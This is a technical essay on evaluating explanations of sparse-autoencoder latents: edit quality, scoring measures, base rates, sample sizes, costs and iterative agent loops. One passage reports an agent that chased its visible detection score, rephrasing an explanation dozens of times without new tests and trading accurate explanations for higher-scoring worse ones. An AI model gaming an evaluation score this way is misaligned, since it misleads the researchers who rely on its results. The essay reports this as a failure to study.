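In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked seven language models to make a prediction and then edit the input so that their prediction would change. In one task, the model read a house's floor area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, and predicted whether it cost more than $1.5 million. The text came from a table with a limited number of combinations, so Mayne and colleagues could test them all and find the smallest edit that would have changed the prediction. This search is impractical in free text, where the number of possible edits is unlimited.

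When prompted only for an edit that would change the prediction, the models usually succeeded but changed far more than necessary. OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time, but its edits overshot the smallest sufficient edit by an average of 16%, 42% and 50% of the full range of the data in the three tasks. To raise a house's predicted price above $1.5 million, it chose the largest house in the dataset in 46% of cases.

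When the prompt asked for the smallest edit that would work, the models usually changed too little. In a task about income, their average success rate fell from 97% to 36%. Across all tasks, they found a smallest sufficient edit 14.9% of the time, up from 2.9% without the instruction. The models seemed unable to predict their own answers. Arithmetic wasn't the main obstacle, since o3 made no mistakes when Mayne and colleagues tested it separately on comparing distances.

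A generator that rewrites test passages has to change a property named in the prompt, not predict its own behavior, so the error rates don't carry over directly. Both kinds of error can still mislead a tester. Suppose the generator has to remove the refund request from a complaint about a kettle. If it also removes the complaint and the angry tone, an inactive latent doesn't show that the request mattered. If it only changes "I would like a refund" to "I was hoping for a refund", the request is still there. A latent that represents refund requests should then stay active, but a tester who trusts the edit would record the activation as unexpected.

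Edits to ordinary text look better when judged by how often they succeed. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) gave ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models a similar task in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, or judged whether one statement follows from another, and then edited the text to change their own answer. The largest model in each family succeeded in 87% to 94% of cases on average, and the smallest in 4% to 51%.

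They measured how close each edit stayed to the original:

closeness = 1 − edit distance / length of the longer text

For the largest models, closeness ranged from 0.75 to 0.92, so the edits left most of the text unchanged. Smaller edits might also have worked, so these were not necessarily minimal.

Kalyvas and colleagues also checked how many of the changes fell on the words that people had marked as justifying the correct answer in each text. Only 50% to 59% of the changes made by the largest models fell on those words, compared with 26% to 34% for the smallest. Changes elsewhere aren't always mistakes, because annotators can miss relevant words and grammar sometimes requires a second change. Even so, an edit that stays close to the original can still change several things that a tester meant to hold fixed.

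Asking the model to list the important words first and then change only those usually kept the edits closer to the original text and put more of the changes on the marked words. But these edits often changed the model's answer less reliably. The words that people or models consider important don't always determine the result.

With a sparse autoencoder, a tester can also measure a rewrite's side effects inside the model. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite read the description of one latent and rewrote documents to remove only the property described. In the most precise setting, the targeted latent's activation shifted by 0.63 on a normalized scale, while other latents shifted by 0.07. In the least precise setting, the shifts were nearly equal, at 0.25 and 0.22. When the researchers kept only latents with high-scoring descriptions in that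 setting, the shifts rose to 0.63 and 0.27. Poor descriptions therefore probably caused part of the imprecision, because they led the rewriting model to remove the wrong thing.

### How to check an edit

For an edit that should change only a word or phrase, the simplest check is to align the two texts and list every replacement, insertion and deletion. Suppose the original is "The kettle arrived cracked and I would like a refund" and the prompt asks for a version without the word "refund". The rewrite "The kettle arrived cracked and I would like my money back" replaces only "a refund". "Sadly, my new kettle was broken, so please return my money" also removes the word, but it changes almost every part of the sentence, so the tester should reject it or ask for another version. To sort large numbers of edits, the tester can score each one by the share of its changes that fall within the intended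 phrase, much like the score that Kalyvas and colleagues used.

Alignment can't validate a full paraphrase, because almost every word is supposed to change. A paraphrase needs the same blind, independent check as a near-miss, with each text labeled separately and in random order. For the reasoning latents, the labeler could be asked whether the writer works something out, what the steps are and what the conclusion is. The paraphrase about ethical risks would have failed this check, because it has a conclusion but no steps.

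A control edit helps show whether any change to the text would affect the latent's activation. In the kettle complaint, the tester could replace "kettle" with "toaster" and leave the request alone. If this reduces the activation as much as removing the request does, the request probably isn't the reason the latent was active.

Even a careful rewrite may contain traces of the generator's style, such as smoother sentences or corrected spelling. *RATE* (2024), a method for studying models that score the quality of chatbot answers, corrects for this with a second rewrite that changes the chosen property back. A language model has then written both of the texts being compared, so the traces of its style should partly cancel out. For the kettle complaint, the generator would first remove the refund request and then restore it. The difference in activation between these two versions estimates the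 request's effect better than the difference between the first rewrite and the customer's original email, provided that both rewrites introduce similar unintended changes.

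## Scoring the results and choosing how many texts to write

The tester now has a set of texts, each labeled as matching the hypothesis or not, and the latent's activation on every token. Even if 18 of 20 matching texts activate the latent and only 3 of 20 near-misses do, most of the latent's activations in ordinary text could still be unrelated to the hypothesis. How good the result is depends on the measure, how common each kind of text is, and how many independent texts were tested.

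### Five measures

Let h be the number of matching texts that activate the latent, s the number of unexpected silences and u the number of unexpected activations.

| Measure | Formula | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | h / (h + s) | Matching texts, which a generator can write |
| Coverage | h / (h + u) | A fair sample of the natural passages that activate the latent, with labels |
| F1 | 2h / (2h + s + u) | One labeled sample in natural proportions, or separate estimates of hit rate and coverage |
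| AUROC | (w + t/2) / n | Matching and non-matching texts with their activations |
| Average precision | average of k / rₖ | The same, but with matching text as common as it is in the corpus |

For AUROC, the tester pairs every matching text with every non-matching one. Of these n pairs, the matching text has the higher activation in w, and the two texts tie in t. For average precision, the tester ranks all texts from highest to lowest activation. If the k-th matching text is at rank rₖ, then k / rₖ is the share of the first rₖ texts that match. Average precision is the mean of this share over all matching texts.

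A small example shows how AUROC and average precision differ. Three texts, ranked from highest to lowest activation, are a match, a non-match and another match. AUROC is 0.5, because the non-match ranks below one match and above the other. Average precision is (1/1 + 2/3) / 2, or 0.83. If the tester adds nine more copies of the non-match, AUROC is still 0.5, but average precision falls to 0.58. AUROC therefore can't show whether matching text is common or rare, and average precision is only meaningful if the test set has realistic proportions of matches and non-matches.

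Unlike the first three formulas, plain accuracy counts the texts that neither match the explanation nor activate the latent, which are nearly all texts. If a latent activates on one text in 1,000, an explanation that matches no text is 99.9% accurate.

### From many tokens to one number

All of these measures require a single activation per text. The usual choice is the highest activation on any token, but one stray token can then determine the result, and longer texts are more likely to contain such a token. If a latent activates for unrelated reasons on one token in 1,000, and tokens are independent, it will activate somewhere in 3% of 30-token texts but 26% of 300-token texts. Matching texts and near-misses should therefore be about the same length.

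Tan and colleagues compared the maximum activation with their own score, the average of the three highest activations, using a latent that GPT-5.6 Sol had chosen for Portuguese. The latent activated on only one token of an English control sentence, "Lisboa, fado, obrigado, pastel appeared on the vocabulary sheet," at 5.56. It activated on three tokens of a real Portuguese sentence about keeping a copy of a document, but never above 2.96. The control therefore scores higher than the real sentence by the maximum but lower by the average, at 1.85 against 2.60. Switching from the maximum to the average raised AUROC from 0.969 to 1.000 over 8 Portuguese sentences and 12 controls.

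With 96 pairs, that improvement amounts to three pairs, so it is a good illustration but weak evidence that averaging is better in general. Averaging suits a hypothesis about whole passages, such as "text in Portuguese", but works poorly for a latent for "can't", because a sentence with three uses could score three times as high as a sentence with one, even though both match equally well. The tester should choose the method that fits the hypothesis before looking at any scores.

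### Where to set the threshold

Hit rate, coverage and F1 also need a threshold above which the latent counts as active. Zero is the obvious choice for a sparse autoencoder, though a threshold of zero doesn't distinguish faint activations from strong ones. At zero, the pooling method makes no difference, because the average of the top three activations is positive whenever the maximum is.

The benchmark's reference latent for Portuguese perfectly separates the 8 Portuguese sentences from the 12 controls at a threshold of 14. With a threshold of zero, it also counts as active on 7 of the controls, so only 8 of its 15 activations are on Portuguese text. Across the benchmark's 20 concepts, the reference latents are above zero on 61% of the hard negatives, but their average AUROC against those texts is 99% because they nearly always activate more strongly on real examples of the concept.

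A threshold of zero tests the strict claim that the latent activates on matching text and nothing else, which is false for most of these latents. AUROC tests the weaker claim that matching text activates the latent more than other text does. Using the latent as an alarm requires a threshold, and 14 is a poor choice if it was picked using the same 20 texts that measure the alarm's quality, because fitting the threshold to those texts can make the alarm look better than it is.

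*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) counts a unit as active on a fixed top fraction of inputs and chooses that fraction using a separate 5% of the units. For latents, a tester could use the median of the nonzero activations in the corpus as the threshold, which is more stable than a fraction of the highest activation. Reporting results at zero and at one higher threshold takes no extra work and would show whether there is a large gap between them.

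### A neuron for pets

Oikarinen and colleagues also asked which measures reliably score a correct explanation higher than an incorrect one. Their opening example has six images (a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a neuron that activates on the first three, so the correct explanation is "pet". The last column below shows intersection over union (IoU), h / (h + s + u), which is the number of images that both match the explanation and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do either.

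| Explanation | Hit rate | Coverage | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Animal | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

"Pet" gets the same hit rate as "dog" and "cat", which are too narrow, and the same coverage as "animal", which is too broad. "Pet" has the highest IoU, and it would also have the highest F1, because F1 equals 2 · IoU / (1 + IoU) and so always ranks explanations in the same order as IoU.

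Oikarinen and colleagues turned this example into two tests. The missing-labels test starts from the correct labels for a neuron and removes a random half of them, which imitates an explanation that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds labels to random inputs until the number of labels doubles, which imitates an explanation that is too broad. A usable measure should give a lower score in both cases. They ran the tests on 18 measures in eight settings, six with image models and two with output neurons of GPT-2 models. They repeated the tests on simulated neurons that follow a concept perfectly and activate on between one in 10,000 and half of all inputs. A measure passed if its score dropped noticeably for more than 90% of neurons in every test.

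The table gives the share of real neurons for which the score dropped.

| Measure | Half the labels removed | Labels doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 46% | 100% |
| Coverage | 99% | 0% |
| F1 | 94% | 100% |
| IoU | 94% | 100% |
| Correlation | 99% | 100% |
| Correlation, on top and random inputs only | 88% | 60% |
| AUROC, activation predicts the label | 53% | 100% |
| AUROC, label predicts the activation | 95% | 59% |
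| Accuracy | 24% | 70% |

Five of the 18 passed: F1, IoU, correlation, cosine similarity, and average precision when the label predicts the activation. Average precision in the direction described above, where the activation predicts the label, was inconclusive because it failed only for simulated neurons that activate on half of all inputs. For these neurons, doubling the number of labeled inputs labels every input, so any ranking gets a perfect score. A generated test set with equal numbers of matching texts and near-misses has about the same balance, so average precision is a poor measure there.

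Most of the failures occur because latents rarely activate. Suppose an ideal latent activates on one text in 1,000, and an explanation covers only half of those texts. The other half count as non-matching, but they make up only about one in 2,000 non-matching texts, so AUROC falls from 1 to 0.99975, which is too small a drop to notice. F1 falls from 1 to 0.67 however rare the latent is, because its formula leaves out texts that neither match the explanation nor activate the latent.

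The same measures also failed when Oikarinen and colleagues replaced the random halving and doubling with real narrower and broader categories for an image model, such as a type of dog in place of "dog".

Even a good measure can fail on a poorly chosen sample. Correlation, for example, passes on a uniform sample but fails on the usual simulation mix of top-activating and random inputs, which seldom includes a case like "2001" that would expose a too-broad explanation. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is why OpenAI's neuron explanations could have high simulation scores but low F1.

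### What the hit rate rewards

Generation scoring measures only the hit rate, so it favors narrow explanations. If a latent responds to all refund requests, "a customer asks for a refund on a kettle" will score at least as well as "a customer asks for a refund", and probably better, because the generator has fewer ways to make a mistake. The trained explanation about Royal Navy ships may be an example of such a narrow explanation.

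Adding corpus passages as negatives doesn't automatically fix this. The labels usually come from the prompt, so a text counts as matching if the generator wrote it for the hypothesis, and every corpus passage counts as non-matching, even though some do match. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that such a data set has missing labels from the start, and that researchers therefore tend to use measures that missing labels don't affect. Those measures can't detect a narrow explanation.

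As a remedy, they suggest either having a separate model label every text, including the corpus passages, or taking the hit rate from generated texts and coverage from labeled corpus text. The second option then combines the two into F1, as in the early study of GPT-2 XL neurons. Near-misses that lie just outside the hypothesis also help. For example, a request for a refund on shoes would activate the refund latent and show that "on a kettle" makes the hypothesis too narrow.

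A hit rate is still useful for ruling out explanations that are completely wrong. Oikarinen and colleagues took neurons whose function they knew, mostly output neurons, and tested how well each measure ranked the correct explanation above incorrect ones. Correlation did best, with an average score of 0.88 out of 1, followed by cosine similarity at 0.87, F1 at 0.81, the hit rate at 0.80 and coverage at 0.67. Most of the incorrect explanations here described something else entirely, which a hit rate easily detects. Explanations of latents more often fail by being slightly too broad or too narrow. Passing both label tests is only a minimum requirement. Cosine similarity passes both, but adding a constant to every activation makes it almost useless for finding the right explanation.

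### Base rates

Return to the invented latent, for which the tester has these results:

- 18 of 20 matching texts activate it.
- 3 of 20 near-misses activate it.
- 2 of 1,000 random passages activate it, after a judge has removed any that match or nearly match.

In the balanced set of 40 generated texts, 18 of the 21 activations (86%) are on matching text. Reporting this as coverage would be a mistake, because half of the set matches the hypothesis, while almost no text in a corpus does. For example, matching text might make up 0.1% of the corpus and near-misses 1%.

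| Kind of passage | Number per 100,000 | Share that activates the latent | Activating passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 100 | 90% | 90 |
| Near-miss | 1,000 | 15% | 150 |
| Everything else | 98,900 | 0.2% | 198 |

Only 90 of about 438 activating passages match the hypothesis, so coverage is about 21%. F1 falls from 0.88 in the balanced set to 0.33. The passages that looked most harmless in the test produce the largest group of activations because there are so many of them.

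The 21% coverage estimate is uncertain. Two activations in 1,000 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.05% to 0.7%, which alone puts coverage between 9% and 31%. The two corpus shares are also guesses. A judge would have to read 10,000 passages, and find about ten that match, to estimate a share of 0.1% directly. The calculation also assumes that natural near-misses activate the latent as often as generated ones do, although the generator wrote its near-misses to be difficult.

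Measuring coverage directly is much easier and doesn't require guessing how common anything is. The tester runs a corpus through the subject model, draws 100 passages at random from those that activate the latent, and has a judge label each one. If 21 match, coverage is between 14% and 30%. The sample has to represent all activations, not just the strongest, so a tester who draws extra strong ones must give them less weight afterwards. The tester still needs the near-misses to explain what the other 79 passages have in common.

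Base rates can also distort detection scores. When Paulo and colleagues compare pipelines, they score explanations on 100 activating and 100 inactive passages per latent. Suppose a latent activates on one passage in 1,000, and its explanation fits every one of those passages and 1% of the rest. A judge who applied the explanation perfectly would misclassify about one of the 200 passages, for an accuracy of 99.5%. In 1,000 natural passages, however, the explanation would fit about 11, and only one of them would activate the latent, a hit rate of about 9%.

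### How many texts

A hit rate of 18 out of 20 is an estimate. The Wilson interval, a standard way to give its range of uncertainty, works for small samples and for rates near 0 or 1:

(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured rate, n is the number of texts, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If every text activates the latent, the lower end of the interval simplifies to n / (n + 3.84).

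| Texts | Interval if 90% activate the latent | Interval if all do |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60–98% | 72–100% |
| 20 | 70–97% | 84–100% |
| 50 | 79–96% | 93–100% |
| 100 | 83–94% | 96–100% |
| 200 | 85–93% | 98–100% |

Ten texts, a common number in the literature, can show that an explanation is badly wrong but not that it is good, since a perfect score is possible even if the latent misses a quarter of matching text. Even twenty are too few for close comparisons. If one explanation gets 18 of 20 and another gets 14, the difference could plausibly be chance.

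Estimating an average over many latents takes far fewer texts per latent. With ten texts for each of 300 randomly chosen latents, the average hit rate is accurate to within about 6 percentage points at worst. Ten texts per latent are therefore enough for a study that compares two types of autoencoder, but too few for a researcher who wants to rely on one particular latent.

These intervals assume independent texts. "I'd like a refund for the kettle", "I'd like a refund for the toaster" and "I'd like a refund for the lamp" are close to being one text, because whatever the latent does on the first it will almost certainly do on the others. If a test set consists of groups of m variants, its effective size is roughly

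n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between results within a group. Twenty texts made from four templates with five variants each, and a ρ of 0.8, are worth about five independent texts. The tester can ask for different situations, speakers and formats instead of more variants, and can count results by template. Texts from a single prompt share habits even without a template, so real intervals are probably somewhat wider than the table suggests.

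Paired rewrites need fewer passages because each passage serves as its own comparison. The control edit is essential because the tester chose originals that activate the latent, so any edit could turn it off. Suppose ten passages each get both edits. In seven, only removing the refund request turns the latent off, and in the other three the two edits have the same effect. If both edits were equally likely to turn it off, a split at least as lopsided as seven to none, in either direction, would occur about 1.6% of the time. The seven pairs in which the edits differ are therefore fairly strong evidence, provided that the passages aren't variants of each other.

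### What a large run costs

An autoencoder can have 100,000 latents or more, so the cost per latent matters. Paulo and colleagues counted the tokens needed to score one explanation on 100 passages and gave the cost using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The last column uses current prices for Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic's *Pricing* lists at $0.10 and $0.50 for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens.

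| Method | Input tokens per latent | Output tokens per latent | 100,000 latents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100,000 latents, Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | 240 | $5,500 | $180 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 249 | $6,200 | $210 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | 46,700 | $219,100 | $7,300 |
| Generated texts (estimate) | 3,200 | 2,000 | $4,000 | $130 |

The estimate for generated texts assumes three calls per latent. One writes 20 matching texts, one writes 20 near-misses, and one labels all 40 in random order without being told which call wrote each one. At about 40 tokens per text, this takes a fifth of the input tokens that detection does but eight times the output tokens, and each output token costs five times as much as an input token. Anthropic bills the repeated part of a prompt at a tenth of the normal input price or less if it is stored, so storing it saves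 a lot on detection but little on generation. A model that reasons at length before it answers could multiply the cost of generation, since providers bill that reasoning as output.

The same generated test would cost more with stronger models, about $2,600 for 100,000 latents with Claude Sonnet 5.5 (at $2 and $10) and about $10,600 with Claude Fable 5.2 (at $8 and $40). For work that can wait, Anthropic halves its prices for batches, and OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists discounts of 30% to 40% for background requests.

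Token counts are a better basis for a plan than dollar amounts from a paper, which go out of date quickly. According to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026), OpenAI cut the price of its cheapest model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by about 80% in July 2026, to $0.20 and $1.20. By September, OpenAI was charging $0.10 and $0.50 for its successor, GPT-6 Luna.

Running the texts through the subject model takes additional compute. Forty texts for each of 100,000 latents come to 160 million tokens, 16 times the corpus sample that Paulo and colleagues used for all their latents together. But one run gives the activations of every latent in the layer, so texts written for one latent can serve as neutral texts from the same generator for all the others, without further runs.

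### Testing in stages

EleutherAI proposed in 2024 to map all latents with methods that take little compute and to use more compute-intensive methods only where needed. The table shows an example of such a plan for 100,000 latents. The numbers of latents in the later stages are invented.

| Stage | Latents | Model | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write explanations | 100,000 | Llama 3.1 70B | $20 |
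| Score them by detection | 100,000 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | $180 |
| Test 40 generated texts and label 100 activating passages | 5,000 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $200 |
| Test paired rewrites | 200 | Claude Fable 5.2 | $90 |

The cost estimate for the last stage is based on 20 passages per latent, with three rewrites of each: one that removes the property, one that restores it and a control edit. This takes about 20,000 input and 7,000 output tokens per latent, which cost $0.44, or $44,000 for all 100,000 latents. A large laboratory could afford that, but checking the edits is a bigger obstacle. A person who spends 15 seconds on each rewrite needs 50 hours for 200 latents and 25,000 hours for the whole autoencoder. Paired rewrites therefore make sense for latents that someone intends to rely on, for example to monitor a model or to support a claim about how it works.

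Fuzzing may be worth its slightly higher price for the first screening. Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well each of 81 explanations fitted its latent's passages. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.59 for detection. It was 0.32 for a still cheaper method, which compares the explanation and the passages by numerical similarity and costs about $50 per 100,000 latents.

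Screening also makes mistakes, and a latent wrongly rejected at the second stage never reaches the third, where it might have passed. Testing a random 200 of the rejected latents at the third stage shows how often this happens. Rare latents need particular care because many that seem dead in the first pass may activate on a different corpus. In an autoencoder with 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, 15% of the latents in an average layer never activated in 10 million tokens of web text. When Paulo and colleagues used text closer to the autoencoder's training data, 1% never activated.

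Selection inflates scores as well. If 1,000 latents each have a true hit rate of 70%, about 28 of them will activate on all of their ten texts by luck. A researcher who keeps the perfect scorers will overestimate the hit rate of those 28. The researcher should therefore test the latents that reach the last stage on new matching texts and near-misses, and use only those results in the final score.

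## Agents that revise the hypothesis and the tests in a loop

When a hypothesis fails its tests, the next step is to write a better one and new texts to test it. Since 2025, researchers have built language-model agents that do this by running texts through the subject model, reading the activations and deciding what to try next. But an agent that keeps revising until it passes its own tests can end up with an explanation that fits those tests better than it fits the latent.

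### How SAGE works

In SAGE, the system that Han and colleagues built, GPT-5 plays four roles. An explainer reads the ten passages with the strongest activations and proposes four hypotheses. A designer writes a test text for each one. An analyzer compares the measured activation with the prediction and chooses one of four outcomes:

- **Accept:** the text activates the latent strongly, as predicted.
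- **Reject:** repeated tests have failed.
- **Refine:** the activation partly fits, so the agent rewords the hypothesis and writes a new text.
- **Refute:** the activation contradicts the prediction. Despite the name, the agent keeps the hypothesis and tries a different text to find out what went wrong.

A reviewer then checks whether every hypothesis has had at least two or three tests, and can request more tests. After at most three reviews, the reviewer combines the accepted hypotheses into a final explanation.

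For the invented refund latent, a run could look like this, if the top passages reach an activation of about 10:

| Turn | Hypothesis | Test text | Activation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A customer asks for a refund | "Please put the £40 back on my card, the lamp never worked." | 0 | Refute |
| 1 | Complaints about online shops | "This website took five weeks to send my shoes." | 0 | Refute |
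| 1 | The word "refund" | "The shop prints its refund policy on the back of every receipt." | 9 | Accept |
| 1 | Money going back to a buyer | "The airline refunded my ticket after the strike." | 4 | Refine |
| 2 | A customer asks for a refund | "I want my money back for these boots." | 0 | Reject |
| 2 | Complaints about online shops | "The seller has ignored all of my emails." | 0 | Reject |
| 2 | Other forms of "refund" | "Both deposits are refundable." | 5 | Accept |

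The final explanation would be "the word 'refund', with weaker activation on 'refunded' and 'refundable'".

Many of SAGE's real explanations have this form. Neuronpedia explained one latent in Gemma 2 9B as mentions of Java exceptions, especially for invalid arguments. SAGE narrowed this to the string "IllegalArgument", with weak activation on "Exception". For a latent in Qwen3-4B, SAGE's explanation includes "amnesty", "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong" but excludes "Ingolstadt", "Amsterdam" and "hamster". This gives a reader little basis for predicting how the latent responds to "gymnast", though it may accurately record the tests.

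The standard for acceptance is also low. A hypothesis with a true hit rate of 50% passes three independent tests one time in eight, and a hypothesis that is too narrow can pass every time.

### SAGE's scores

Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's one-pass method on ten random latents in each of four layers of three subject models. Both methods used GPT-5 and the same top-activating passages. Generative accuracy is the share of sentences written from the explanation that activate the latent above half its maximum on those passages. Predictive accuracy is the correlation between predicted and real activations on held-out corpus passages.

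| Subject model | Generative, one pass | Generative, SAGE | Predictive, one pass | Predictive, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, layer 23 only | 0.12 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, average of four layers | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-4B, average of four layers | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 2B, average of four layers | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

Across all 12 layers, generative accuracy rises from 0.30 to 0.59 and predictive accuracy from 0.64 to 0.71. The larger gain is on a measure similar to the loop's own test. SAGE keeps hypotheses whose texts activate the latent, and generative accuracy is the share of texts written from the resulting explanation that activate it. The improvement is real because the scored texts are new, but an explanation that only names the right token can achieve it. The gain in predictive accuracy, which is measured on corpus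 passages, is better evidence that the descriptions improved. In layer 11 of Qwen3-4B, that gain was zero, although generative accuracy rose from 0.12 to 0.23.

Each layer's average covers only ten latents, so it rises by 0.1 if a single latent goes from never activating on the generated sentences to always activating on them. SAGE also uses much more compute than a single pass, so the best of several one-pass explanations would have been a fairer baseline.

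### Newer agents

SAGE's score does not penalize an explanation that is too broad, as long as the generator happens to write texts that activate the latent. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, add near-misses, an idea they take from *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, which used sentences similar to the activating ones to refute overly broad explanations. Their input score combines the hit rate H with the share B of near-misses on which the latent stays inactive:

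S = 2HB / (H + B)

Liu and colleagues' agent, DAFI, has up to ten rounds to bring both H and B to at least 0.8. On 100 latents from Gemma 2 2B, it scored 91.4%, compared with 78.3% for SAGE. DAFI's first explanations already scored 82.1%, so part of its lead did not come from revision. Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, reached 94.0% on 25 latents with no token limit, but used 13.3 million tokens per latent, compared with 0.76 million for DAFI.

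If the hit rate is low, DAFI narrows the hypothesis to the observed token pattern and rewrites the matching texts. If too many near-misses activate the latent, it adds exclusions and writes harder near-misses. Both repairs tend to narrow the hypothesis, and the score does not measure coverage.

One of Liu and colleagues' own examples shows the problem. DAFI can place each token in the subject model's vocabulary directly after the marker that opens a text and record which ones activate the latent. For one latent, this scan found the strongest activations on "InThe" (40.25) and "inthe" (29.00), followed by Italian words such as "Nei" (21.75) and "Nella" (17.75). In Neuronpedia's passages, the token that most often activated it was the English word "the". Yet the hypothesis "Italian prepositional articles such as *nel*, *nella*, *nei* and *nelle*" had a perfect hit rate and a perfect near-miss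 score, even though it leaves out the scan's strongest activations and most of the known activations in natural text.

The scan still provides useful evidence. Another latent stayed at zero on all 255,994 tokens when each was tested alone. DAFI then repeated the scan with "Despite" before each token and found 39 that activated the latent, including "flawless" and "soundness". A fixed set of test texts would probably have missed these activations.

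Other evidence that revision helps is weaker than it looks. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando let their agent revise each latent's explanation up to four times, then ranked all versions on seven measures. A revised version came first for 64% of latents with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude Sonnet 4, which they present as a consistent improvement. But if the original and four revisions were equally good, a revision would come first 80% of the time by chance. The results for Gemini and Claude are close to that, and the result for GPT-4o mini is below it, perhaps because some runs stopped early and had fewer revisions. Individual cases are more convincing, such as the agent's finding that a latent first explained as expressions of knowledge about technology actually responded to informal French.

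In *Automating Interpretability with Agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne found that their agent did no better on average than EleutherAI's one-pass pipeline. On 27 latents from Gemma 2 2B, the agent scored 81.6% on a combination of detection, fuzzing and numerical similarity, and the pipeline scored 83.8%. The agent could see its score as it worked. In one run, it rephrased an explanation 45 times in a row for a 2% improvement without running any more tests. In several other runs, it found a correct explanation partway through and then revised it into a worse one.

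The detection score led the agent toward worse explanations. A researcher explained one latent as activating on parts of "so far", "thus far" and "to date", and this explanation scored 59%. The simpler explanation "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5%. Parkhamchuk and Payne think the judge model has trouble applying explanations with several qualifications. An agent that maximizes such a score will learn to leave the qualifications out.

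Loops may be most useful for latents that a single pass explains badly. *Multi-shot AutoInterp* reports 7.7% greater prediction accuracy than existing methods on difficult latents. Cost is another reason to reserve loops for such latents. Parkhamchuk and Payne spent $0.39 to $1.70 per latent with Claude Haiku 4.5, so 100,000 latents would cost $39,000 to $170,000.

### From a concept to a latent

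In the experiments above, the agents started with a latent and looked for a description. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's system can also search for latents that fit a request, such as Spanish text. SAEScientist-Bench, which Tan and colleagues released in September 2026, tests how well agents do this. The agent receives a concept, such as Portuguese text, and has to find the latent that best represents it among the 131,072 in one layer of Gemma 2 9B. It still has to write informative texts and interpret the activations, but the concept stays fixed and only the candidate latent changes. The results therefore reflect skill at testing more than skill at rewording a hypothesis.

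The benchmark has 20 tasks, which cover 17 concepts in two layers. An agent can submit up to 64 texts at a time and either ask for the most active latents or measure particular ones. It decides when to stop, within a one-hour limit. Tan and colleagues ran ten agents three times on each task, then tested the chosen latents on texts that the agents had not seen.

| Measure | Best agent | Its score | Expert reference |
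|---|---|---|---|
| Selectivity | Kimi K3 | 92.91 | 98.92 |
| Rank | Claude Opus 5 | 75.35 | 100.00 |
| Steering | Grok 4.6 | 31.47 | 57.75 |
| Average of the three | Kimi K3 | 65.82 | 85.56 |

Selectivity is a rescaled AUROC, 100 · (2 · AUROC − 1), so guessing scores 0 and perfect separation scores 100. Rank measures how prominent the latent is among all latents on matching texts, relative to the reference latent. For steering, Tan and colleagues add the latent's decoder direction to the model's activations while it answers ordinary requests, and GPT-4o rates how strongly the answers express the concept. The steering score is the increase in this rating over the stronger of two controls, one with no intervention and one that adds a random direction of the same length.

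The latents that agents chose may be closer in selectivity to the reference latents than these figures suggest, because Tan and colleagues had used the same evaluation texts to validate the reference latents. The reference latent also isn't always the best choice for steering. For real estate listings, two latents that agents chose had steering scores of 90 and 94, against 39 for the reference, but they also caused broken or repetitive output in a third to a half of cases.

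Liu and colleagues' work makes the large gap in steering less surprising. They examined 215 latents for which they had good descriptions of both the activating text and the words the latent makes more likely. For 71% of them, the two descriptions did not express the same concept. One latent activates on text about tourism but makes the names of destinations such as Malibu and Kauai more likely. A latent can therefore detect a concept very well without making the model write about it.

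### Writing a good test and reading it correctly

GPT-5.6 Sol's search for a Portuguese latent shows how much a well-planned sequence of tests can reveal. Sol began by listing the 80 most active latents on each of eight Portuguese passages. The latent it eventually chose was on none of these lists. After Sol extended the lists to 500 latents and used new texts, that latent appeared on nine of 12. Sol then compared the remaining candidates across topics and languages, and in its last test extended a short thank-you message step by step:

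| Text | Activation |
|---|---|
| "Obrigado" ("Thank you") | 1.01 |
| The same thanks, extended to six words | 5.49 |
| The same thanks, extended to a long sentence | 8.48 |
| A list of eight Portuguese words and names | 2.58 |
| An English sentence about Portuguese words | 2.63 |

The latent seems to respond to connected Portuguese rather than to individual words. The word list scored only half as much as the six-word phrase despite being longer, so length alone probably doesn't explain the rise from 1.01 to 8.48.

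Claude Opus 5 also wrote a good test for Portuguese but misread the result. It translated a Portuguese passage about buying bread into Spanish and English, so the three texts differed in language but not in content. Its candidate latent reached 3.81 on the Portuguese version, 1.19 on the Spanish and 4.50 on the English. Opus 5 submitted this latent for Portuguese even though its stronger response to English made it a poor choice.

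GLM-5.2 made a similar mistake when it dismissed an activation of 70.25 on a patient history without symptoms. The steering test later supported the interpretation GLM-5.2 had rejected, which was that the latent responds to the format of clinical notes. When Tan and colleagues steered the model with this latent and asked it to introduce itself in two sentences, it described a 32-year-old man with high blood pressure and began a list of "key findings" with his age and gender.

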